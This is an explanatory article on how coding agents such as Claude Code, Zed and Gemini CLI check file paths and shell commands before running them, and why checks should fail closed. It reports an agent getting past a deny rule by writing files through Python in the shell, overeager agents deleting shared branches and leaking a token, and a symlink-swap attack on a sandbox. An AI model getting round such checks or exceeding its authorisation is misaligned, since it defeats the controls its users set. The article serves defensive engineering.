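# Fail-closed permission checks in coding agents: file paths, shell commands and remote approval

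## How a coding agent decides whether an action may run

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands on the developer's own computer. Examples include Claude Code (from the AI company Anthropic), OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Each has a permission check, which is code that decides whether an action the model proposes runs at once, waits for approval or is refused. Like other software, these checks have bugs. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) counted 171 public security advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass approval of shell commands. A common cause is that the check approves a command based on one interpretation, but the computer runs it according to another.

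### From proposal to execution

When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, the model cannot run anything itself. It produces text, which may include a tool call, a request in a fixed format for the agent program to carry out one action. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a manual page for people who build agents on the company's Claude models, describes how this works for commands run in a shell, a program such as Bash that interprets lines of command text and starts other programs. The model's reply contains a block that names the tool and the command, such as `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. The application extracts the command, runs it in a shell session that it owns, and sends the output back to the model, which then produces another tool call or an answer in words.

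The application controls the shell process, the time limit and the safety checks. One shell process stays alive across calls, so if a command changes the working folder, the next command starts in the new folder. The same command can therefore act on different files at different points in a session.

The permission check runs after the model requests a command and before the shell executes it. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code in Manual mode can read files inside the working folder and run a built-in set of read-only shell commands without approval. Other shell commands and nearly all file edits need approval. The approval prompt shows the proposed command, and the user can approve it once, approve it along with similar future commands, or reject it.

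Often nobody sees that prompt any more. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start by default in auto mode, where a separate model, called a classifier, judges each proposed action instead of the person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the user's own rules still apply before the classifier does, but that auto mode ignores allow rules so broad that they would let arbitrary code run.

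### Why the model's own judgement is not enough

Current models can correctly explain what a deletion command does but still propose the wrong deletion. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from an internal log. In one, the model deleted branches from a shared code repository after misreading an instruction. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third, it tried to alter the structure of a live production database. Anthropic attributes these to overeagerness, meaning that the model tried to solve the user's problem by taking a step the user had not meant to authorise. Mistakes about scope, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy, are a separate cause. A misaligned model pursuing its own goal would be another.

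Another risk is prompt injection, which is text in a file or web page that steers the model into actions its user did not ask for. A coding agent reads other people's text in source files, build logs and bug reports, and any of it may contain such instructions. How often this works depends heavily on the model. Anthropic commissioned a test from the firm Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that with the permission safeguards off, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against its own latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison between companies deserves some caution, because the testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model and used their own browser connection, without the protections that either company builds into its browser products. Even the lower rate is a risk, since an attacker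 can plant the same text in many projects.

A check outside the model helps because persuading the model does not change the check. Claude Code enforces its permission rules in its own code. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in a prompt or in a project's notes affect what the model attempts but not what the program allows.

The auto-mode classifier is separate from the agent, but it is also a language model. Anthropic removes the agent's prose and tool outputs from the classifier's input, so a hostile web page can't directly influence it. The classifier can still misjudge what a user has agreed to. In Anthropic's first published evaluation, the full system let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions.

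### Allow, ask and deny

A permission rule usually gives one of three verdicts. *Allow* lets the action run without approval, *ask* holds it for approval, and *deny* refuses it. A rule in Claude Code names a tool and, in parentheses, a pattern. For instance, `Bash(git log *)` covers every use of `git log`, the command that displays a project's history. The asterisk makes this a glob pattern, in which certain symbols stand for any text.

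Several rules may match the same call, so Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. For example, if a developer denies every command for `aws`, the command-line client for Amazon's cloud, but allows the one that lists stored files, that command stays blocked. A deny rule in either the developer's personal settings or the project's shared settings overrides an allow rule in the other. Anthropic documents one exception. On a machine with neither organisation-managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, a type of add-on called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

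This order is inconvenient because an allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad prohibition. But it also means that nobody has to work out which of two overlapping patterns is more specific, and that a careless allow rule cannot undo a prohibition someone else wrote.

When no rule matches a call, a check that uses a permitted list asks about the call or refuses it, while a check that uses a forbidden list runs it. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of university teaching slides, includes the instructor's own settings as an example of a forbidden list. They allow every shell command except about twenty that are known to be destructive, such as reformatting a disk. The slides advise students not to start with these settings, because the deny list "cannot block what it does not match". The instructor relies instead on habits such as saving work to a remote copy and reviewing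 every change. Anthropic advises people who build their own agents to use a permitted list, because a forbidden list misses any command that its author did not anticipate.

A permitted list offers little protection if even one entry is too broad. By Anthropic's count, 5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had allowed every shell command. Another 43% had allow rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives.

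### A path and a line of text

A file edit and a shell command reach the permission check in very different forms. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* describes an editing tool that receives a replacement as separate fields for the file's path, the exact text to remove and the text to insert. The application can therefore identify the file without parsing a command, compare its path with the rules and then open that same path.

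A path can still lead out of the workspace, the folder tree in which the agent is supposed to work, by moving up to a parent folder or passing through a symbolic link, a file system entry that points somewhere else. The check can prevent this by working out the path's real location before comparing it with the permitted folder. The UT Austin slides include a function that does this in a few lines.

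A shell command reaches the permission check as a single string, which a separate program, the shell, interprets after the check has finished. *Shell Operation*, a section of GNU's Bash manual, lists the steps Bash follows. Bash breaks the text into words and operators, replacing any aliases (user-defined abbreviations), and groups the words into simple and compound commands. It then performs expansions, which turn patterns into lists of file names, and sets up redirections, which send output to a file or take input from one. It executes the commands after completing these steps.

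The permission check has to predict from a command's original text what Bash will pass to the program. For example, `ls *.py` lists the Python files in a folder. The check has only the pattern `*.py`, which Bash replaces with the names of matching files when the command runs. That is harmless here, but it means the text alone does not determine what the program will receive.

So the check needs its own parser to split the line into separate commands and their arguments. One line may contain several commands, called subcommands, and each can do something different. In Li's general definition, a gate parses the string, applies its rules to the commands it has extracted, and returns allow, ask or deny. On allow, it passes the *original string* to a shell, which parses it again. Nothing in this arrangement ensures that the gate and the shell interpret the string the same way.

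Even if a permission check interprets a shell command correctly, it can't control what the programs started by that command do. For example, `npm test` runs the project's own scripts, and a rule that matches the text `npm test` doesn't restrict what those scripts do. A sandbox restricts them by having the operating system limit what a process and its child processes can access. These limits don't depend on how the command is interpreted, so they still apply if the permission check makes a mistake.

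### Failing closed and failing open

The manual page for the Bash tool includes a short sample check. It splits the command into words and rejects the command if the splitting fails, if the first word is not one of nine listed programs, or if a shell operator appears as a separate word. Anthropic calls this "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary" because the sample splits text more crudely than Bash does. Anthropic recommends running the whole session inside a container or virtual machine.

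Still, the sample correctly fails closed on text it cannot split, meaning that it doesn't let an action run when it cannot reach a sound decision. A check that let the action run in that case would fail open. But the sample fails closed only on errors it detects. If it splits a line wrongly without raising an error, it may approve the action, and no default can prevent that.

MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes failing open as a design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than others available. According to the entry, the usual motive is to "fail functional" and keep administration and support costs down. Developers of coding agents face the same pressure, since every refusal interrupts somebody's work.

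The underlying idea goes back at least to the shared computers of the 1960s. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder list eight design principles for controlling who may use what on such machines. One of them, *fail-safe defaults*, is "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. They argue that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse a legitimate request, which someone soon reports, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let them in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The same argument supports giving a coding agent a list of permitted actions rather than a list of forbidden ones.

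Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles is *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant this to cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They were suspicious of any system that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Claude Code's "don't ask again" option remembers approvals in this way. Approval for a shell command lasts indefinitely within a repository, while approval for file edits lapses when the session ends. Saltzer and Schroeder did not regard their principles as absolute rules, but they treated a violation as a symptom of possible trouble and a reason to review the design.

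### When asking fails closed

The *ask* verdict corresponds to what the glossary of the 1975 paper calls a "prescript", a rule that must be followed before access and that makes room for human judgement about whether the access is needed. Agent programs often ask the user when the check is inconclusive, for example when a command will not parse. Whether that counts as failing closed depends on what happens after the program asks.

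Suppose a team publishes its website only through a build server, so its shared settings deny `git push`, the command that sends changes to the common repository. A developer asks the agent to fix a typo, and the model proposes one long shell command that fixes it, commits the change and pushes it. The permission check can't parse the command, so it can't tell whether the deny rule matches, and it asks for approval.

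If the developer reads to the end, notices the push and declines, nothing happens and the check has failed closed. If the developer has already answered forty prompts that afternoon and presses yes, the push goes out. In an unattended run, where no one is present to answer, the outcome depends on how the program handles an unanswered prompt.

There is a further problem even with the careful developer. The team had already decided about pushes, so the right verdict was deny, and the prompt handed one person a choice that the team had taken away. Asking is a safe fallback only where no prohibition applies. A check that cannot rule one out should refuse. (The damage in this case is a corrected typo that appears a little early.)

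Users are also worse at judging permission prompts than the design assumes. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, but most are probably harmless, so that figure is weak evidence by itself. In a controlled study by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts, and 143 of them (13.6%) caught it. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic published the result in support of replacing manual review with its classifier. Even allowing generously for both, a prompt is weak protection if the permission check relies on it for everything the check could not understand.

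Three questions apply to any permission check. The first is whether the check read the same thing that ran. The checker and the shell may interpret the same command string differently, and a file path may lead to a different location than its name suggests. The second is whether the decision came before the action. An approval is useless if the action has already started, or if the file or command changes between the check and its use. The third is whether, when the check could not decide, the action stopped, ran, or went to a person who might not be there, under a rule that had already forbidden it.

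## Claude Code: which files a path rule covers

In Claude Code, the rule `Edit(docs/**)` lets the agent change files in a folder called `docs` without approval if it is on the allow list, and forbids those changes if it is on the deny list. A project may have several folders called `docs`, and the rule may cover only some of them. Which ones it covers depends on how the pattern begins, which settings file contains the rule, whether the rule allows or denies, and sometimes which folder the session is in when the agent proposes the edit.

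### Patterns and anchors

Claude Code has two kinds of path rule, `Read` and `Edit`. According to Anthropic's documentation, both use the syntax of a `.gitignore` file, which lists the files that the version-control program Git should ignore. One asterisk matches text within a single file or folder name, so `docs/*.md` covers the Markdown files directly inside `docs`. Two asterisks also match across subfolders, so `docs/**` covers everything below `docs`. A bare file name matches at any depth, which suits a rule such as `Read(.env)` because projects often keep passwords and access keys in files of that name.

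Each pattern starts from a particular folder, its anchor, and matches nothing outside it. The opening characters set the anchor:

- `//path` starts at the root of the file system.
- `~/path` starts at the user's home folder.
- `/path`, in a project's settings, starts at the primary working folder. This is where the session began, unless the user has since moved the session with the `/cd` command.
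- `path` or `./path` starts at the current folder, which can change as the agent works.

In a Claude Code rule, a path that begins with a single slash is relative to a folder that depends on which settings file contains the rule. This is easy to get wrong, because on macOS and Linux such a path is normally absolute. In a developer's user settings, which apply to all projects, `/secrets/**` refers to a `secrets` folder inside `~/.claude`, where Claude Code keeps those settings. A deny rule for `/secrets/**` there doesn't protect the `secrets` folders in the developer's projects.

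In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation still called the single-slash anchor the project root. The current wording is more exact, because a session can start in a subfolder. Claude Code also has a local settings file for one developer's own rules in one project. This file is usually at the top of the repository, but Anthropic notes that a single-slash rule in it still starts from the primary working folder.

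When a relative pattern names a single folder, the files it covers depend on whether the rule is allow, deny or ask. As an allow rule, `Edit(src/**)` covers only the `src` folder directly inside the current folder. As a deny or ask rule, it covers every `src` folder at any depth below the current folder. Both readings err towards withholding permission, because an allow rule that is too narrow gives the developer an extra prompt, while a deny rule that is too narrow leaves a file unprotected.

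Until version 2.1.214, in July 2026, an allow rule for `src/**` approved writes to any folder named `src` in the tree. This was a particular problem in large repositories that hold several projects, each with its own `src`. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.213 to v2.1.214 Major Updates*, tested the fixed version on a small folder tree, with `Edit(src/**)` as the only allow rule and nobody present to answer prompts. Claude Code created a file in the top-level `src` but not in `packages/app/src`. Ishikawa made only one attempt at each location and did not test the old version, but the result matches the documentation.

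### The same folder with each anchor

Suppose a developer called Ana has two repositories in her home folder:

```
/home/ana/
├── app/                    (repository)
│   ├── content/a.md
│   └── old/content/b.md
└── course/                 (repository)
    └── content/c.md
```

She starts a session in `app` and gives it access to `course` as an additional working folder. The shared settings in `app` contain one deny rule, which should stop the agent editing `app/content`. Under Anthropic's rules, the four ways of writing it cover these files:

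| Deny rule in `app` | While the current folder is `app` | After the agent moves to `course` |
|---|---|---|
| `Edit(//home/ana/app/content/**)` | `a.md` | `a.md` |
| `Edit(~/app/content/**)` | `a.md` | `a.md` |
| `Edit(/content/**)` | `a.md` | `a.md` |
| `Edit(content/**)` | `a.md` and `b.md` | `c.md` |

The absolute path is correct on Ana's machine but doesn't work for a colleague with a different user name. The home-folder version works for anyone who keeps the repository in the same place under their home folder. The single-slash version is the most portable, and it keeps covering the same files when the agent changes folder in the shell. The relative version covers one file too many at first, then applies to a different repository after that change.

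None of these rules applies if Ana starts her session in `course`. Claude Code reads a project's shared settings only from the folder where the session is based, and adding `app` as an extra folder does not load its permission rules. A session that starts in `app/old` does not load them either, because Claude Code does not look in parent folders for the shared settings file. To protect `app/content` in all her sessions, Ana needs the home-folder or absolute version of the rule in her user settings.

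When several settings files apply, Claude Code combines their rules and still checks deny rules first. Each path rule keeps the anchor set by the file it came from. Claude Code ignores allow rules in a project's shared settings until the user has accepted a dialog that lists them, so a downloaded project's settings can't grant access without the user's approval. Deny and ask rules, which restrict access, don't need this approval.

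A pattern that begins with an exclamation mark exempts files from the deny rules listed before it. For example, `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)` blocks all files ending in `.env` except those named `sample.env`. The exception applies only to rules from the same source, so a project's settings can't cancel a deny rule in the user's settings. An exception also can't unblock a file inside a folder that another rule blocks as a whole.

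### A deny rule in the wrong repository

Something close to the last row of the table happened in a real project. *Claude Code deny rules* (Bell Main, 2026) describes a training course in secure software development, with the code in one repository and the teaching material in another. Both repositories had a `content` folder. The teaching material was full of fake credentials and insecure code for learners to find. Bell Main had committed the deny rule `Edit(./content/**)` to the code repository to keep the agent out of its `content` folder.

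The session started in the code repository and then moved to the other repository, where the work was. The rule then applied there instead, so Claude Code refused edits in the folder the agent was supposed to change and no longer refused them in the folder the rule was written for.

Bell Main could see the refusals but not the loss of protection, and at first thought a content-safety rule was reacting to the insecure examples. Meanwhile, the agent made the same edits by running Python in the shell, which the path rule did not cover. It disclosed this and later wrote that it should have asked first. It also traced the refusals to the dot at the start of the rule. The code repository's rule for its `.env` file began with the same dot, so that file had lost its protection too.

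The obvious repair is to delete the dot, leaving `/content/**`. Bell Main held back this change pending a test in a fresh session, where Claude Code must refuse both an edit and a shell write to the protected folder. The test is repeated with the current folder set to the top of the repository, a subfolder and the other repository. That seems right, since the new anchor depends on where a session starts, and the problem came from a session that started in one place and worked in another. Passing the shell part of the test will take more than a new anchor, though, because a path rule alone does not stop a Python script.

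The project also used hooks, which are user-supplied scripts that Claude Code runs before a tool call and that can block the call. A security review that Bell Main assigned to another AI agent found that these hooks failed open. They did not handle relative or linked paths, and if a helper program was missing, they exited without reporting an error. Claude Code blocks the action when a hook exits with code 2. If the hook fails in any other way, the action goes ahead unless the user has configured the hook to block on failure.

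Until June 2026, Claude Code had its own defect in matching hook conditions, which limit a hook to certain calls, for example by path pattern. The release notes *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.176* list a fix that makes documented patterns such as `Edit(src/**)` and `Read(.env)` match correctly. The defect did not affect permission rules. But if a protective hook's condition failed to match, the hook would not have run, and its owner would have had little reason to notice.

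### File tools and shell commands

An `Edit` rule applies to all of Claude Code's built-in tools for editing files. A `Read` rule applies to the built-in tools that read and search files, and to files the user mentions in a prompt, though Anthropic describes this coverage as best-effort. A `Read` deny rule also stops the Edit and Write tools from changing files at the denied path, but it doesn't stop the notebook editing tool. Claude Code accepts path rules written for the Write tool, such as `Write(docs/**)`, but never matches them against anything, so a deny rule written this way has no effect.

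Path rules cover less in the shell. Claude Code applies them to file commands it recognises, such as `cat` and `sed`, and to files named in redirections. Anthropic has widened this coverage over the year. On November 9, it extended the path checks for `cp` and `mv`, which copy and move files, to commands that give the program's full path (Anthropic, 2026). But a recursive search may name only a folder and still read a forbidden file inside it. A Python or Node script can open any file the user can, even if the command that starts the script doesn't name that file.

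For those cases Claude Code has a sandbox, which is off by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed shell commands can by default write only to the working folders and a temporary folder, but can read almost the whole computer, including credential files. The built-in file tools run outside the sandbox, so the Read tool can still open a file that a developer has blocked in the sandbox's settings. The University of Vermont's help page *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* says the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

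When the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds the `Read` and `Edit` deny rules to the sandbox's limits, so one rule can cover both the file tools and a Python script. In Bell Main's session, this would probably have blocked the shell edits too, but it would also have enforced the rule in the wrong repository.

The two systems resolve conflicts differently. Suppose a developer wants to hide the home folder from the agent, apart from the current project. In the project's sandbox settings, the developer can deny reading `~/` and allow reading `.`, the project folder. The narrower path wins, so commands can read the project. The equivalent permission rules would block the project too, because there the deny rule comes first. (The University of Vermont's page, from August, has an allowed path always beating a denied one in the sandbox. Under Anthropic's October wording, a denied folder inside an allowed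 one stays closed.)

In the sandbox settings, the leading slash in `/tmp/build` makes it an absolute path, as it does elsewhere on the computer, but in a permission rule the path starts at the rule's anchor. Copying a path from one list to the other can therefore change which folder it refers to.

On October 30, 2026, Anthropic added `blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, a setting that blocks the Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools from writing to any path outside the working folders. It applies in every permission mode, including the one that skips approval prompts. It doesn't use path patterns, so users can't anchor it to the wrong folder. It covers only those three tools, so shell commands still need the sandbox.

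### Symbolic links and swapped links

A path can match an allowed pattern and still lead to a file the rule was not meant to cover. UT Austin's slides give the example of `exports/latest`, which appears to lie inside the permitted folder but is a symbolic link to payroll data outside it. A check that looks only at the path's text will approve it.

Claude Code checks both the path the agent requested and the location it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. If Claude Code can't resolve a path, for instance because its links form a loop, the Read, Edit and Write tools refuse the operation. Edit and Write also refuse if the path to be written is itself a link, and direct the model to the link's target. Before version 2.1.268, a deny rule could miss a file if the rule named the file's folder through a link and the agent used the real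 location. This mattered on macOS, where `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`.

Resolving the path is not enough, because another process can change a link after the check and before the program opens the file. Programmers call this a *time of check to time of use* defect. When Claude Code's file tools open a file, they confirm that the path still leads to the approved location.

The code editor Zed has the same problem in its sandbox. Its agent can ask the user for temporary write access to a folder. On Linux, Zed then passes the folder's path to Bubblewrap, a program that builds a restricted view of the file system for the command. Suppose a malicious agent that can already write to a project folder asks for access to a subfolder. The user will probably agree, since the request seems to give the agent nothing new. Just after the user approves, a second agent replaces the subfolder with a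 link to the user's home folder. If Bubblewrap follows that link, the command can write to the home folder, including the file that lists who may log in to the computer remotely.

The swap works only if it happens between the user's approval and the moment Bubblewrap receives the path. Zed says this interval is usually a few hundred microseconds, but the agent can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Zed reports that its sandbox detects the swap and does not run the command. Refusing is right because the user approved a folder in the project and never saw the new destination. As in Claude Code, the sandbox does not cover the agent's file-editing tool.

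### What goes wrong in practice

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, by Zhong, Liao and colleagues, contains the largest collection of such failures. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without approval.) It covers 290 public reports from 2024 to 2026 of agents misusing files, across 13 agent frameworks, the programs that carry out a model's tool calls. Of these reports, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database.

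The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the agent correctly carried out a destructive request from the user. They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed damage, 49 as demonstrated attacks, and 83 as weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand to develop their categories. An AI agent then cross-checked those labels and proposed labels for the rest, which the researchers reviewed.

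Of the 207 incidents and attacks, 44% involved unwanted writes, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. Of those with a known location, 42% reached outside the project, into home folders, system files or credentials. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was clear, the user could not fully undo the damage.

One report could have several causes. Zhong and colleagues found a failure by the model in 168 of the 290, such as pursuing the wrong objective or ignoring an instruction. The user's role was a cause in 105, mostly because the user had turned approvals off or granted them in advance. The framework played a part in 226, more than either. These were its most common failures:

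| Framework failure | Reports |
|---|---|
| No policy for the operation, or one that was too loose or too strict | 130 |
| A policy for the built-in tools that did not extend to shell commands | 77 |
| A filter on command text that the agent or an attacker got around | 52 (55 in the paper's text) |
| A sandbox that was absent, switched off or defeated | 41 |

Shell commands accounted for 65% of the damage, which supports the concern about scripts that open files on their own. But the study's claim that policies cover only the built-in tools is too broad for Claude Code today. We mostly can't tell from the 130 reports in the top row how often developers misplace an anchor, because that category also includes missing policies and the vendors' own defaults.

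The counts can't show how often agents cause damage, since nobody reports the sessions that go well. They also don't reliably show which product is safest. Claude Code has the most reports (97), but that may reflect how many people use it and how readily they file public issues.

Zhong and colleagues' remedy is YoloFS, a layer in the Linux file system that applies rules to each file access, whichever tool or script makes it. A read that needs approval waits until the user answers, because a leaked secret can't be made secret again. Writes and deletions go to a staging area, where the agent can reverse them and the user can inspect them before they reach the real files. The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command had a hidden destructive effect. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part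 of the task, but the user could still reject them in the staging area.

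## Zed and Gemini CLI: splitting a shell command and combining the verdicts

A shell command is harder to check than a file path because one line can start several programs. Zed and Gemini CLI both split the line into subcommands, match each one against the user's rules and apply the strictest verdict to the whole line. They differ in how they handle text that the check can't fully interpret in advance, such as a variable that Bash fills in when the command runs. Zed refuses most lines containing such text, while Gemini CLI relies more on asking the user.

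### Split, match and combine

In outline, the procedure is:

```
decide(line):
    commands = parse(line)
    if parsing failed, or commands is empty:
        return ask or deny, never allow
    verdicts = match(c) for each c in commands
    if any verdict is deny:  return deny
    if any verdict is ask:   return ask
    return allow

match(command):
    if a deny rule matches:   return deny
    if an ask rule matches:   return ask
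    if an allow rule matches: return allow
    return ask
```

The `match` function follows the order in Zed's *Tool Permissions*. If none of the user's patterns matches, Zed uses the tool's default or, if the user hasn't set one, the global default. The global default is to ask unless the user changes it to allow or deny.

Suppose a developer's only rule allows `git status`, and the model proposes `git status && date`. Bash runs `date`, which prints the current time, only if `git status` succeeds.

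| Subcommand | Matching rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `git status` | allow | allow |
| `date` | none | ask |
| Whole line | | ask |

A check that compared the rule with only the start of the line would match `git status` and allow the whole line, including `date`, which nobody had approved. `date` is harmless, but the same check would allow any other command in its place.

If the developer had denied `date`, the check would refuse the whole line, including the permitted half. This is stricter than it needs to be, but the agent program passes the original line to the shell in one piece. To run only the permitted half, the program would itself have to split the line and reproduce the effect of `&&`.

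Combining the verdicts can go wrong even when the command is split correctly, as happened in OpenAI's Codex until December 2025. *Refactor execpolicy fallback evaluation* (zhao-oai, 2025) explains that Codex collected verdicts only from subcommands that matched a rule. When a permitted subcommand appeared alongside one that matched no rule, Codex therefore allowed both and skipped its general test for dangerous commands. The fix runs a fallback evaluation on every subcommand that matches no rule, as the last line of `match` does in the pseudocode.

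If the list of commands is empty, a check that every command has permission will pass, so Zed also requires the parser to have found at least one command.

With one exception, Zed applies the strictest verdict. If the user has set the default to deny, Zed refuses an unlisted command run alone, but asks the user about a line that joins that command to one on the ask list.

### Priorities in Gemini CLI

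Gemini CLI combines the verdicts on subcommands in the same way, but it chooses differently among the rules for each subcommand. Under its *Policy engine*, each rule has a priority from 0 to 999, and the matching rule with the highest priority applies, whatever its verdict.

This makes exceptions possible. A developer who wants a prompt for every `git` command except `git status` can write an ask rule for `git` with priority 100 and an allow rule for `git status` with priority 200. In Zed or Claude Code, the ask rule would always override the allow rule.

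However, a careless allow rule with a high enough priority can override a prohibition. A user's rule can't override an administrator's, because Gemini CLI divides each rule's priority by 1,000 and adds a base number, 4 for user rules and 5 for administrator rules. A user's rule can therefore reach 4.999 at most, which is below any administrator's rule.

Two rules of equal priority can also conflict. In Gemini CLI, the order of the rules then determines the outcome, according to *Agent Permission Gates Research* (2026), an audit of the source code of five agents as of August 8. The audit recommends that deny win instead, which seems right because few developers would expect rule order to decide whether a prohibition holds.

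Rule priorities apply only within a subcommand. One denied subcommand blocks the whole line, whatever the priority of the rules that allowed the others. Gemini CLI's *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)* describes the same behaviour for the product's older command lists under the label "Command chaining disabled", which is misleading because chained commands still run if every part has permission.

### Text patterns, tokens and syntax trees

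All of this depends on finding the subcommands correctly. Of the eight agents Li examined, Cline uses text patterns and a simple check of the words in the command, Roo Code uses a library that splits text into words, and Continue builds a syntax tree with a hand-written parser. The other five, including Gemini CLI and Codex, use tree-sitter, a parsing library common in code editors. Zed, which is not among the eight, also uses a full parser.

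These methods give different results even on harmless lines:

| Line | Text pattern | Token splitting | Syntax tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git status && date` | one string that contains `&&` | two commands | two commands |
| `echo "build && test"` | one string that contains `&&` | one command | one command |
| `for i in 1 2 3; do date; done` | one string that contains `;` | three fragments | a loop that contains `date` |
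| `echo $HOME` | the characters `$HOME` | the characters `$HOME` | a variable with an unknown value |

Zed's rules use regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. For example, `^cargo\s+(build|test|check)` matches text that starts with `cargo`, followed by whitespace and then `build`, `test` or `check`. This works well for one command in a predictable form, but a pattern alone can't distinguish an `&&` that joins two commands from one inside a quoted message, so Zed splits the line before it applies the patterns.

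A pattern must also cover every way of writing the same command. Zed has built-in rules against deleting the whole disk, the home folder and a few other critical folders. These rules have to match the deletion command with any combination of its options. Zed checks them against both the original line and each subcommand.

Small errors in patterns are easy to miss. The quick-start example in Zed's documentation is supposed to require approval for `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, but its pattern, `sudo\s+/`, matches only when a slash follows. Zed would still ask about other uses of `sudo`, because the example's default for terminal commands is to ask. If the default were to allow, many of them would run without approval.

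Gemini CLI converts a tool call to JSON before testing a rule's pattern against it. The symbol `^`, which normally matches the start of the text, therefore matches the start of the JSON rather than the start of the command. Gemini CLI advises users to avoid `^` and offers a simpler setting, `commandPrefix`, for matching the start of a command.

Token splitting breaks a line into a flat list of words and operators, keeping quoted text together. A flat list can't represent one command inside another. In the loop above, splitting at the semicolons produces `for i in 1 2 3`, `do date` and `done`, none of which is a command on its own. A cautious check would prompt the user to approve all three, although the loop only prints the time.

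A token splitter also needs a policy for malformed text, such as an unclosed quotation mark. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* makes the closing quotation mark optional and forbids the parser to raise an error when it is missing. That can work for a program that only summarises commands, but it would be a mistake in a permission check, which would get a list of commands with no warning that the list might be wrong.

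A syntax tree records which parts of a line contain which others. According to the source code of cc_toolgate, a command checker written in Rust, the advantage is that the grammar handles quotation marks, loops, nested commands and blocks of text supplied as input. The check then only has to walk the tree and collect the commands.

Tree-sitter returns a tree even for text with errors, because code editors have to display half-typed code, and it marks the faulty parts. A permission check has to look for those marks and treat them as a failure to parse. The grammar itself may also contain mistakes, and because several agents share one, a single mistake can affect them all, as Li found with Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe.

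The parser's grammar must also match the shell. Zed's documentation lists more than a dozen supported shells, including PowerShell and the Windows command prompt. Zed reads them all with a parser for Bash-like text, on the grounds that it can handle how each one joins commands. The rest of their syntax differs more from Bash, so the parse tree is probably less reliable for it.

Even a correct parse tree doesn't show what a program will do with its arguments. Some programs that normally only display a file can also write to a file named in their arguments, and a rule that matches only the program's name can't distinguish the two uses.

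### Values that exist only at run time

In `echo $HOME`, Bash replaces `$HOME` with the path of the user's home folder before it runs `echo`. Similarly, Bash runs a nested command first and puts its output into the outer command. The check can identify the variable or the nested command, but it doesn't have the text that Bash will replace it with.

Zed refuses such lines. Its check rejects commands that contain variables, nested commands or calculations for the shell to perform. Feldman added this rule in a source code change, *Reject shell substitutions in terminal tool commands*, because a pattern cannot match a value the shell has not filled in yet.

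Zed used to look inside nested commands and check those against the rules too. One test used a line that prints a file whose name comes from another command's output. All the programs in the line had allow rules, so Zed allowed it. The parser had identified every program correctly, but the rules did not cover which file the line would print. Since the change, the same test passes only if Zed refuses the line.

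The earlier approach also had security holes. OSV's *CVE-2026-44466* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes how Zed could miss commands nested inside shell arithmetic. OSV's *CVE-2026-44463* (2026) describes how Zed ignored variables set just before a command on the same line when it matched the command, although a variable can change what a program does. Version 0.229.0 fixed both defects.

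If such an assignment's value is plain text, Feldman's change makes the assignment part of the text that the pattern has to match. A rule for `git log` therefore no longer covers `git log` with an assignment in front of it, but the developer can write a rule that includes the exact assignment.

Feldman also replaced the approval prompt with a refusal for lines that don't parse, such as one that ends in `&&`. This is better for a team that has forbidden `git push`, because a developer can't then approve a push by mistake.

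Gemini CLI still looks inside nested commands. According to *Agent Permission Gates Research*, it breaks a line down recursively, including commands that only start another command, and checks the parts. Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* page gives no separate rule for variables. This approach interrupts less work than Zed's refusal, but it has the same problem as Zed's old test, because approving every program in a line doesn't establish what those programs will act on.

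The audit found that when Gemini CLI can't parse a command line, it falls back to a stricter verdict in its normal modes. In YOLO mode, however, it runs the unparsed line unless the line matched a rule that restricts the command's arguments.

According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex splits a line into separate commands only if the line contains nothing but plain words and the operators `&&`, `||`, `;` and `|`. It doesn't split lines that contain variables, nested commands, redirections or `*`. Feldman's list of forbidden constructs doesn't include `*`, although the check can't reliably predict which file names Bash will substitute for it.

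### Redirection to a file

A redirection needs separate treatment even when its text is clear. In `git log > notes.txt`, `git log` only reads the project's history, but Bash writes the output to `notes.txt` and replaces anything already there, so an allow rule for `git log` doesn't cover the write to that file.

Gemini CLI therefore asks for confirmation when it detects a redirection, even if an allow rule matches the command. A developer can prevent the prompt by adding `allowRedirection = true` to the rule. The exception applies only to that rule, so if a line joins two commands that both use redirection, the rules for both must permit it.

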